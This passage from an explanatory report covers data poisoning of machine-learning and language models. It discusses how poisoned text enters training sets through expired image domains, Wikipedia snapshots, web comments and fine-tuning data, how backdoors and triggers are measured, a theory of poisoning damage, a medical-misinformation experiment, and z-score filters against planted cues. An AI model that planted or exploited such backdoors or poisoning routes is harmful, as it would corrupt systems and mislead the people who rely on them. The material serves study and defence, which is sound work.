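# Spurious Correlations and Hidden Triggers Learned from Poisoned Training Data

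## How poisoned data enters training and how its effects are measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples or alters a few existing ones, and the model learns from them during ordinary training. For language models, the poisoned examples are often text on the open web. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a notice from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines data poisoning as the distribution of online content designed to corrupt a model's training data. A poisoned model may perform worse than it should, or it may pass ordinary tests and misbehave only under a condition the attacker chose.

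Attackers first poisoned the training data of statistical spam filters to make the filters block legitimate mail, according to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that made hidden triggers in neural networks widely known.

### Why a model picks up false cues

A model is a function F with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters θ. Each training example pairs an input x with the answer z that the model ought to give. A loss function L measures how far the model's answer falls from z, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all S examples as small as possible:

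θ* = argmin over θ of (1/S) · Σ L(F_θ(x_i), z_i)

For a spam filter, x is a message and z is "spam" or "not spam". For a language model, x is a stretch of text and z is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

The formula contains nothing about why z is the right answer. Suppose a spam filter trains on 10,000 messages. The word "lottery" occurs in 300 of them, and 290 of those are spam. Relying on the word lowers the average loss, so training gives it weight. Now suppose a small bank's name also occurs in 300 messages, and 290 of those are marked as spam because someone with a grudge submitted them. The counts are the same, so training gives the bank's name weight too.

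The same formula shows why a little poison can work. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned (the poison rate), the average splits in two:

average loss = (1 − ε) · (average loss on clean data) + ε · (average loss on poisoned data)

When ε is 0.001, the second term is tiny. But training can lower it with almost no increase in loss on the clean examples, as long as the poisoned examples do not contradict them, and a model with millions or billions of parameters usually has enough capacity to fit both.

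The grudge-holder's messages are *poisoned data*, meaning training examples that someone added or altered to change what the model learns. Everything else is *clean data*. The link between the bank's name and spam is a *spurious correlation*, which holds in the training data but for reasons unrelated to the task. Spurious correlations can also arise without an attacker. *DORA* (2022), a study of what image networks represent internally, distinguishes false cues that someone plants on purpose from those that occur naturally and go unnoticed in the data. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it, although the attribute does predict the label within the training data and only fails to do so elsewhere.

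A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model builds on a spurious correlation. *Be Persistent* (2024) repeats the standard example of a network that detects grass instead of cows. Researchers use these terms loosely, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, but the distinction is useful because a model can train on data that contains a spurious correlation without learning the shortcut. *Overfitting* is narrower and means fitting particular examples instead of a pattern. For example, an overfitted filter might memorise one mislabelled newsletter and block exact copies of it while letting similar newsletters through.

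The usual illustration of the last two terms is a stop sign. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The misclassification is the *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input condition, the *trigger*, is present. Here the trigger is the sticker. On signs without a trigger, the network's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

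Poisoning can therefore end in four rather different ways:

- The model gets worse in general. Random errors are an inefficient way to achieve this, since modern networks tolerate a great deal of label noise, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).
- The model applies a false cue to ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues describe "allergy attacks" on Autograph, a program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic as it ran. Poisoned traffic led it to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic.
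- The model gives a wrong answer on inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a set of 400 million, or 0.00025% of it, and succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model misclassify the particular picture they had targeted.
- The model acquires a backdoor, which works on any input that the attacker, or an unlucky user, combines with the trigger.

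### Where poisoned data gets in

Most early work on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. Carlini and colleagues examined whether this was possible in practice and found two ways to poison public data sets.

Attackers can poison image collections that consist of web addresses with captions, because people who train on them download the pictures later, sometimes years later. By then some domains have expired, and a new owner can serve different pictures from the old addresses. Researchers found that control over at least 0.01% of the images in each collection they studied cost less than $60 a year. They bought a few of these domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

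Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia, because training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it permanently, and the snapshot process went through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get alterations into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, based on the error in predicting when each article would be copied and 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverted changes. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers did not edit any articles themselves, and they doubted that rates this high would ever occur, because Wikipedia blocks abusive accounts and limits the pace of edits. The 6.5% is therefore better read as a measure of exposure,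 though it is still far above the poison rates that earlier attacks had needed.

Six of the image collections now publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader check whether a picture has changed. But the check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint, mostly because websites resize and re-encode images. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed delaying each snapshot to give editors time to correct bad edits. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

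Wikipedia is also a small part of training data, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether comments that strangers leave on other websites end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, the number an earlier experiment had found sufficient for a backdoor.

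By Carlini's estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would touch about 0.004% of the corpus. Comments could reach about thirty times as much. This comparison counts only documents, though, and developers tend to give Wikipedia extra weight. Graf and colleagues also worked on stored copies of pages, so they could not see what spam protection the live sites run, and they tested only one filtering pipeline. They tried advertisements too, but these did not work because the text of an ad never reaches the scraped page. When developers used a model to rewrite web text before training, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, so this kind of cleaning works best on poison that looks odd.

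Planted text can also be true. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of animal-welfare advocates that includes one of the three researchers. The edits were sourced and followed Wikipedia's rules. The researchers further trained a small model on these passages and an equal number of unrelated ones, and the ten documents with the most influence on animal-welfare questions were all the advocates' edits. This evidence is limited because the edits made up half of the training set, the comparison texts were not about animals, and the study measured how well the model predicted text rather than what a chatbot told users. The case still shows that the boundary of data poisoning is blurry, since data counts as poisoned because of the purpose behind it, and a filter for falsehoods would not catch sourced facts.

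After pretraining a model on web text, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset that often comes from outside. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) reports that poisoned code can enter a company's own model this way from public repositories. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes crowdsourced instructions and contractors' data as another route. A hundred bad examples make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 but a negligible share of a pretraining corpus. A customer who outsources the whole training run, the case Gu and colleagues considered, is even more exposed because a dishonest trainer can change the procedure as well as the data.

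Human ratings are the remaining entry point. In post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. A rater can poison this data by always choosing the worse answer when a certain cue is present. There is little public evidence about this kind of poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, names preference data among the targets but reports finding no figures on how often any kind of poisoning happens.

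### Three measures

Because a backdoor is by definition absent most of the time, one accuracy figure cannot describe it. Three figures do better. *Clean accuracy* is how often the model behaves correctly when no trigger is present. *Attack success rate* is how often the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present. *Near-trigger accuracy* is how often the model behaves normally on inputs that resemble the trigger but are not it. Here are invented counts for a sign reader whose trigger is a yellow square sticker:

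| Test signs | Number | Read as "stop" | Read as "speed limit" | Read as something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs without a sticker | 1,000 | 970 | 5 | 25 |
| Stop signs with the yellow square (the trigger) | 200 | 8 | 190 | 2 |
| Stop signs with some other sticker | 200 | 150 | 44 | 6 |

Clean accuracy is 970/1,000, or 97%; attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%; and near-trigger accuracy is 150/200, or 75%. An ordinary test set contains only signs like those in the top row, so the buyer of this model sees 97% accuracy and is satisfied. The backdoor is rather imprecise. It fires on 44 of the 200 wrong stickers in the bottom row, so someone who tried a few stickers at random would probably notice it.

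An attack success rate also needs a baseline. If an unpoisoned model misreads 10 of the 200 signs with yellow squares as speed limits, perhaps because the sticker hides some of the lettering, then five points of the 95% are not due to the poison. Graf and colleagues report their results with this correction. They planted text favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favourable sentence. Their largest poisoned model did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model of the same size. This 19-point effect shrank to 2.6 points after instruction tuning, which turns the raw model into an assistant.

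### What has happened outside laboratories

People try to influence chatbots by filling the web with text. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* calls this "LLM grooming" and describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that publishes over three million articles a year and seems hardly designed for human readers. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, report on 73 leaked files from a Moscow agency that planned Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks to shape what chatbots tell people. One plan, for Germany, involved 200,000 web pages and the monthly "training" of six AI platforms, according to Fakty's *Росія намагалася маніпулювати відповідями ШІ* (2026). These are plans and do not prove that anything worked. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank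 to Influence AI Search Results*, describes an Israeli-funded site that publishes AI-written essays for the same purpose. Some artists poison data to defend their work. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, slightly changes pictures so that image models trained on enough of them without permission learn to connect a word with the wrong objects.

Much of the seeded text can probably influence an assistant's answers without entering training. Many assistants search the web while they answer, and a page they find becomes part of the input for that reply. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the influence ends when the page drops out of the search results. Training on the text does change the parameters, so the influence outlasts the page and can depend on a trigger. Asking the same question with search switched off is a simple first test of whether the influence comes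 from search or training.

The best measurements so far suggest that sources tied to hostile states reach AI answers mainly through search. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations; openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. Exposure did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to coordinated interference. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) adds that seeding can still work where mainstream outlets have published nothing on a subject, because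 searches then find the seeded sites. The American Sunlight Project's estimate of at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine per month in the EU combines survey shares with search trends and is much rougher.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case, up to December 2026, of a backdoor reaching a deployed model through its training data, and the nearest reports describe other kinds of compromise. Vectra AI supports its claim that the threat is no longer theoretical by citing malware that researchers found in a popular model repository in May 2026, but that was malicious code rather than behaviour a model had learned. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* covers a Microsoft researcher who demonstrated a working backdoor by editing ten of a model's neurons directly, without poisoned data. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring,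 since victims of a well-made backdoor would have little reason to look for it.

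## Hidden compromise compared with a general loss of performance

Poisoning that makes a model worse for everyone is fairly easy to notice, but poisoning that makes it fail only on a few inputs chosen by the attacker is harder to detect. In the older terms of computer security, the first is an attack on *availability*, which stops people from using a system properly, as when someone floods a website with traffic. The second is an attack on *integrity*, which leaves the system running but makes it do something wrong, as when someone changes one balance in a bank's records.

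*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by which of these properties the attacker wants to violate. For predictive models such as classifiers, its index lists general data poisoning under availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning under integrity. Availability also covers attacks on a model's energy use and response time, so a model can lose availability while its accuracy stays the same. For generative models such as chatbots, the index lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity. It lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, presumably because a trigger can make a model reveal confidential information. NIST has since reported an error on the first page of the index, so some of the finer placements may change.

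The taxonomy covers only attacks and leaves out unintentional flaws that make a model inaccurate. A developer who sees quality drop will usually suspect such a flaw first, such as a bug in the data pipeline or a badly chosen learning rate. They may throw the model away and train a new one without learning that someone attacked it. General damage can therefore force the victim to retrain, but it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants a lasting effect.

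### How much general quality the poison costs

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how general quality declines as the poison rate rises. They used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next, and over N tokens

perplexity = exp( (1/N) · Σ −ln p )

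If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The damage is the relative increase on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%.

The researchers pretrained models from scratch, with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters, in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models. For each poison rate, they trained a poisoned model and a clean one with the same design, number of training tokens and training schedule, and tested both on the same clean text. The poisoned examples were short chats in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was random characters in some runs and French in others. The poison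 had the form of a backdoor, but the reported law concerns its side effects on text without the trigger. A small part of Δ may arise because the poisoned model trained on slightly less clean text, since both models trained on the same total number of tokens.

The results fit a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

C sets the overall scale, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the amount of poison decreases. If an attacker uses a tenth of the poison, the damage falls by a factor of 10^a. Halder and colleagues report that a is close to 1 early in training, then falls towards 0 in the smaller models and rises above 1 in the larger ones as training continues.

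The exponent matters a great deal at low poison rates. In the invented example below, three models all suffer 10% damage at a poison rate of 10%, but their exponents differ:

| Poison rate ε | Δ if a = 0.5 | Δ if a = 1 | Δ if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.0000001% |

A developer might notice a 1% rise in perplexity, but a 0.001% rise would almost certainly be lost in the ordinary variation between training runs. Among models that had each been trained on a token budget suited to their size, both C and a were higher in the larger ones. If this held at lower poisoning rates too, heavy poisoning would degrade larger models more than smaller ones, but light poisoning would degrade them less, so overall quality would be an even worse warning sign for them.

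That assumption is doubtful. The researchers acknowledge that their poison rates are well above those in backdoor research, and they expect the exponent to change at very low rates. Backdoors need far less poison. The 250 documents mentioned earlier come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), where that number was enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. That experiment also used perplexity, but measured it after adding the trigger to 300 test prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The power law describes what happens when the trigger is absent, so it should not be used to predict how little poison a backdoor needs.

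### Why a smooth model would give an exponent of 2

The fractional exponent is surprising, because the standard argument predicts a = 2. A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show why. Suppose the clean data pull θ towards 0, with a loss of θ²/2, and the poison pulls it towards 1, with a loss of (θ − 1)²/2. At poison rate ε, training minimises

(1 − ε) · θ²/2 + ε · (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the loss on clean data is ε²/2. Doubling the amount of poison moves the parameter twice as far but quadruples this loss. This happens because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away from it barely raises the loss.

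Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if three conditions hold. The losses must be smooth enough for a power series to describe them near the best clean solution, the clean loss must curve upwards in every direction from that solution, and training must reach the new minimum. Then the parameters move in proportion to ε, and Δ generally grows with ε². Special cases can produce other whole-number powers, but never fractional ones.

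Real training doesn't meet these conditions, partly because it stops early. A model learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. After a training time T, it has learned little in directions whose curvature is well below 1/T. Halder and colleagues assume that a model has many such nearly flat directions, and they found evidence of this in a model with 168 million parameters. Under their assumptions, the part of the clean data's lesson that the model has yet to learn shrinks as T^(−β). Meanwhile, the poison's influence grows as T^γ, since a small push moves the parameters a long way in a flat direction. Where the two effects balance, the exponent is

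a = 2β / (β + γ)

For example, a is 1.5 when β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25. If β is very large, meaning that few nearly flat directions are left to learn, a returns to 2.

For the smaller models, the researchers offer a different explanation. Training moves such a model towards a point that is not quite the best one for the clean test text, so the test loss is not flat there, and the damage starts out proportional to ε. This explains an exponent of about 1 much better than one near 0. At any fixed training time, the predicted damage is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε². If both are positive, the sum grows at least in proportion to ε, so the exponent can't fall below 1. The derivation gives an exponent of 0 only if training lasts longer as the poison rate falls, but the experiment compared models at matched training times. The researchers present their account of language models as a plausible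 mechanism that rests on several untested assumptions, and that seems right.

They also solved a much simpler regression model exactly, and it is more informative about hidden damage. Each training example carries information about one feature, and τ limits how far a poisoned example can pull the model's estimate. When every feature appears in plenty of clean examples, the poison shifts each estimate a little and adds damage on the order of (ετ)². When each feature appears in only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can outweigh them. The poison then badly distorts the estimates for a few features, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds damage on the order of ετ². With a poisoned share of ε = 0.001 and τ = 10, and leaving out constants, the added damage is 0.0001 when clean examples are plentiful and 0.1 when they are scarce, a thousandfold difference from the same share of poison.

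A trigger that never occurs in the clean data is like a feature with no clean examples. This is only an analogy, since Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether their triggers worked, but it fits the finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough even when there was far more clean text. Adding clean text lowers the poison rate, but if none of it contains the trigger, none of it contradicts what the model learns about the trigger from the poison.

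### What an ordinary test can detect

Suppose a developer tests each new model on 100,000 prompts, and the previous one answered 90% correctly. If poisoning lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the new model makes 1,000 extra errors. If the two results are treated as independent samples, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 130 errors, so the developer can be confident that something has gone wrong.

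Now suppose that accuracy is unchanged but the model has a backdoor, and that its trigger occurs in one out of ten million ordinary prompts. The probability that the trigger appears anywhere in the test is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. Even then, the developer would see one strange answer among some 10,000 ordinary errors. It would take about 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once. Running the same test again for every new version doesn't help either, because a fixed set of prompts either contains the trigger or doesn't.

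Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If p is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · (clean accuracy) + p · (accuracy when the trigger is present)

If the trigger appears in one in ten million inputs, a model that fails every time it appears loses at most 0.00001 percentage points of accuracy. Published backdoors also tend to have little effect on performance in clean tests, from the street-sign classifier to later experiments with agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

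The low value of p is a poor measure of the danger because it describes ordinary users, not attackers. Someone who knows the trigger can include it in every prompt or put it in a document that the model will read. The attack success rate is the relevant figure, but the developer can't measure it directly without knowing the trigger.

Many attacks fall between these two cases and affect one group of inputs, such as questions about a certain company. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 test prompts concern that company and that the model's accuracy on them drops from 90% to 50%. That adds 200 errors, or 0.2 percentage points overall, which a developer could easily put down to chance. The developer would see the 40-point drop only by thinking to score those 500 prompts separately.

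### False medical claims without a trigger

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this intermediate kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, by planting false medical information in it. The false text made up a tiny share of the tokens. Models trained on the poisoned data gave more harmful answers to medical questions, but their scores on the usual medical benchmarks stayed normal.

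The attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about an affected subject may receive the false claim. In NIST's terms, this damages the model's integrity, because the model remains useful but gives wrong answers on subjects the attacker chose. Like a backdoor, it leaves the overall scores intact, but it is much easier to find. A doctor who asks the model about an affected drug has a fair chance of seeing the error, while the same question would not expose a backdoor unless it included the trigger.

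Benchmarks probably miss the damage for the same reason as in the company example. A medical exam covers all of medicine, so only a few of its questions are likely to touch the poisoned subjects. The format may also matter, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, whereas a patient's open question requires the model to produce the answer itself.

Alber and colleagues poisoned some medical concepts, left others alone as controls, and counted how often these concepts occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. If the regression model applies here, rare names should be easier targets, because there are fewer accurate passages to outweigh a false one. Most of the mentions came from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, and its archive of full papers.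 A training set can therefore draw most of its medical content from scientific literature and still be vulnerable to poisoning through the rest.

The same harm could arise without an attacker. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, said in NYU Langone's account of the work that relying on unverified training data leaves models open to inaccurate information in general. Dangerous advice harms a patient just as much if the false web page behind it was an honest mistake. The distinction matters more to the developer, because an attacker can choose the subject and repeat the false claim as often as necessary.

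One proposed safeguard is to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check needs no information about who poisoned the data or how. It should catch a false drug claim whatever its origin, as long as the database covers that drug. It is harder to apply to tasks such as writing code or giving opinions, which have no comparable list of correct answers.

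### How the four outcomes compare

Adding clean data reduces a general loss of performance by diluting the poisoned examples. If the developer doubles the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the poison rate roughly halves. By the power law, the damage then falls by half if a is 1 and by three-quarters if a is 2. In the other cases, the developer needs clean data relevant to what the model learned wrongly, such as accurate text about a drug if the model learned a false claim about it.

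Repair is also harder to confirm for a backdoor than for a general loss of performance. A developer can rerun the usual tests to confirm that general quality has recovered, but those tests gave normal results while the backdoor was present, so normal results after a repair are little evidence that it is gone. The table applies these differences to the four outcomes from the start of the report, with the medical experiment in the second row.

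| Outcome | What standard tests show | Who can set it off | Does more clean data help? | What repair means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of performance | Lower accuracy or higher perplexity | Nobody has to; every user is affected | Yes, by lowering the poison rate | Retrain without the poison, or go back to an earlier model |
| False cue or claim that affects ordinary inputs | Often a normal overall score, with a drop on the affected subject | Any user whose input contains the cue or raises the subject | Yes, if it includes enough counterexamples | Correct the cue or claim, then test that subject separately |
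| Wrong answer on inputs picked in advance | Normal scores, unless the test includes those inputs | Anyone who submits one of those inputs | Mainly if it closely resembles those inputs | Find the inputs and correct the answers |
| Backdoor | Normal scores | The attacker, or a user who happens to include the trigger | Little, unless it shows normal behaviour with the trigger present | Break the link between trigger and behaviour, often without knowing the trigger, and find a way to check that it is gone |

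## How poisoned examples teach a spurious correlation

The spam filter in the first section learned to treat a small bank's name as a sign of spam because someone had marked 290 of the 300 messages containing the name as spam. Logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to build such a filter, lets us follow this learning step by step.

### How a cue gains weight

The model gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and turns the total into a probability q that the message is spam:

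s = b + Σ w_j · x_j

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here x_j is 1 if the message contains word j and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the word's weight, and b is a constant. The label y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The loss is −ln q for a spam message and −ln(1 − q) for a legitimate one. Training changes each weight in small steps that reduce the total loss, and differentiating the loss gives the size of each step:

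change in w_j = η · Σ x_ij · (y_i − q_i)

The sum runs over all messages i, and η is a small constant. A message without the word has x = 0, so it contributes nothing. Each message with the word raises or lowers the weight in proportion to the difference between its label and the current prediction.

Suppose an attacker takes 100 harmless messages, adds a made-up word to each, and marks them as spam. At first the model gives each a 10% chance of being spam, because everything else in it looks legitimate. Each message therefore pushes the new word's weight up by 0.9, for a total of 90. No clean message contains the word, so nothing pushes the weight down. If the other weights stay fixed, learning proceeds like this:

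| Weight of the planted word | Predicted chance of spam | Total push from the 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 50 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 10 |
| 6.6 | 98.8% | 1.2 |

The push shrinks but never reaches zero, because q never reaches 1. The weight therefore keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights, which many developers add, balances the push. The weight for "lottery", by contrast, settles without a penalty because the word occurs in 10 legitimate messages as well as 290 spam messages. Once the average prediction for those 300 messages is 96.7%, the downward push from the legitimate messages equals the upward push from the spam.

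Much of the total push comes from the false labels. If the attacker had added the made-up word to 100 messages that the model already rated 99% likely to be spam, the total push would have started at 1 instead of 90, because the model could already predict the label from the other words.

A neural network has many layers between the words and the final score, but the difference between the right answer and the prediction still drives its training. A language model has one such difference for every token that could come next. The lower layers also learn which patterns to detect, so a cue can be a single word, a phrase, a writing style or a combination of features.

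### Rare cues and common cues

Now suppose the attacker uses a common word that already appears in 5,000 clean messages, half of them spam. These messages counteract the 100 poisoned ones. A model that used only this word would estimate the probability of spam as the share of spam among all 5,100 messages, which is 2,600/5,100, or 51%. That corresponds to a weight of only 0.04.

A real filter also uses the other words in a message. If it already classifies the clean messages with 99% confidence, they do less at first to hold down the common word's weight, because their predictions nearly match their labels. With the other weights fixed, the common word's weight then settles at about 1.2. This raises the predicted chance of spam for the poisoned messages from 10% to 27%, so the filter would still let them through.

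A standard statistic measures how lopsided a word's labels are, given how often the word occurs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used it to find accidental cues in language datasets:

z = (p − p0) / √( p0 · (1 − p0) / n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of them with a given label, and p0 is the share to expect if the word had no connection with the label. With two equally common labels, p0 is 0.5. The made-up word occurs in 100 examples, all with the target label:

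z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 100) = 10

For the common word, p is 2,600/5,100:

z = (0.5098 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 5,100) ≈ 1.4

More generally, k poisoned examples added to m balanced uses of a word give z = k/√(m + k). The attacker would need about 760 poisoned examples to give the common word a score of 10.

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, and after a strict correction for that many tests, a word needs a score of about 5 to count as suspicious. The made-up word scores well above that and the common word well below it. A rare cue therefore takes few poisoned examples to teach, but is easy to detect by counting. A hundred poisoned uses of a common word are hard to detect, but the model also learns little from them.

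A word can score high without anyone having planted it. A word that occurs in 10,000 messages, 55% of them spam, also scores 10. Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The highest-scoring words for "neither" were "for" and "to". A model trained on SNLI learned these slight imbalances. Given only a single high-scoring word, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than it did for low-scoring words.

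Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove such a cue. Gardner and colleagues model the bias of the people who write or select examples as a probability r of discarding an example that goes against the cue. The share of examples with the favoured label is then 1/(2 − r), however many examples there are. If r is 0.5, the share stays at two-thirds while z grows from 3.3 with 100 examples to 33 with 10,000.

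Gardner and colleagues also take the strict position that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" shouldn't decide whether a film review is positive, since it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. This standard is sensible for measuring understanding, but they acknowledge that a company that only wants to sort reviews would lose accuracy by ignoring the word.

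### Filtering planted cues by their z-scores

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats backdoors as spurious correlations that someone creates on purpose. If this is right, the same statistic should detect backdoors.

The researchers poisoned 20% of the training examples in four datasets: film reviews, potentially offensive posts, news stories, and question-passage pairs, where the model judges whether the passage contains the answer. They gave each poisoned example the label the attacker wanted. The planted cue was a few rare strings of letters, a fixed extra sentence, or a rewording of the text into one unusual sentence structure. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each dataset. Without a filter, the attack success rate was at least 95.9% in every case, while clean accuracy stayed within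 1.5 points of an unpoisoned model's.

To filter the data, He and colleagues computed a z-score for each combination of word and label, using the label's share of the whole training set as the expected rate p0. If a word's score was at least about 18 standard deviations from the average, they deleted the examples that contained the word and had that label. They scored pieces of grammatical structure the same way, and their main filter applied the structure test and then the word test. This filter needs neither a trained model nor data known to be clean.

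The table shows the attack success rate after filtering. The figure in brackets is how often an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer on the same altered inputs, so it is roughly the best result a filter could achieve.

| Planted cue | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News stories | Questions and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 9.0% (9.0%) | 32.8% (32.6%) | 0.7% (0.6%) | 5.6% (5.4%) |
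| Fixed sentence | 3.4% (2.9%) | 37.1% (38.5%) | 0.7% (0.7%) | 5.2% (4.2%) |
| Sentence structure | 29.7% (16.9%) | 59.3% (59.0%) | 99.5% (4.1%) | 19.1% (3.9%) |

The filter almost completely removed the effect of the rare strings and the fixed sentence. An unpoisoned model makes nearly as many of the same errors on reworded offensive posts, so the 59.3% for those posts does not show that the filter failed. He and colleagues suspect that the rewording garbles some of the texts, in which case part of the attack's apparent success comes from damaged input.

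The filter failed on the news stories. It found 92.8% of the reworded examples, but the roughly 1,550 it missed made up 2.3% of the filtered training set and were enough to keep the attack success rate at 99.5%. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the remaining examples may still be enough to teach the cue.

The filter also deleted between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and the attack. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average, so these datasets apparently had more examples than training required. A developer with little data might lose more accuracy.

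Common words also worked as triggers. When the researchers planted them instead of rare words in two of the datasets, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the word test reduced that to between 5% and 9%. This fits the arithmetic above, because a 20% poison rate means thousands of poisoned examples. Adding 8,000 of them to 5,000 balanced uses of a word gives a z-score of 70.

A poison rate of 20% is thus a fairly easy setting for the filter. The results at 1% were mixed. For reworded texts, the word test cut the attack success rate from 87.1% to 4.4% on questions and passages, but only from 75.6% to 38.2% on film reviews.

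The method works only if the defender counts the right kind of feature. When He and colleagues scored pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the attack with rare strings still succeeded 100% of the time. They had inserted the strings at random positions, so each string probably had many different neighbours and no single pair occurred often. They didn't test triggers based on writing style. The calculation also needs a label for each example, which ordinary web text used for pretraining doesn't have. Clean fine-tuning data can't guarantee a clean model if the model had a backdoor before fine-tuning.

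### Why models prefer simple features

In most datasets, several features predict the label. A network could in principle learn to use all of them, but it often relies on just one, and research from 2020 helps explain why.

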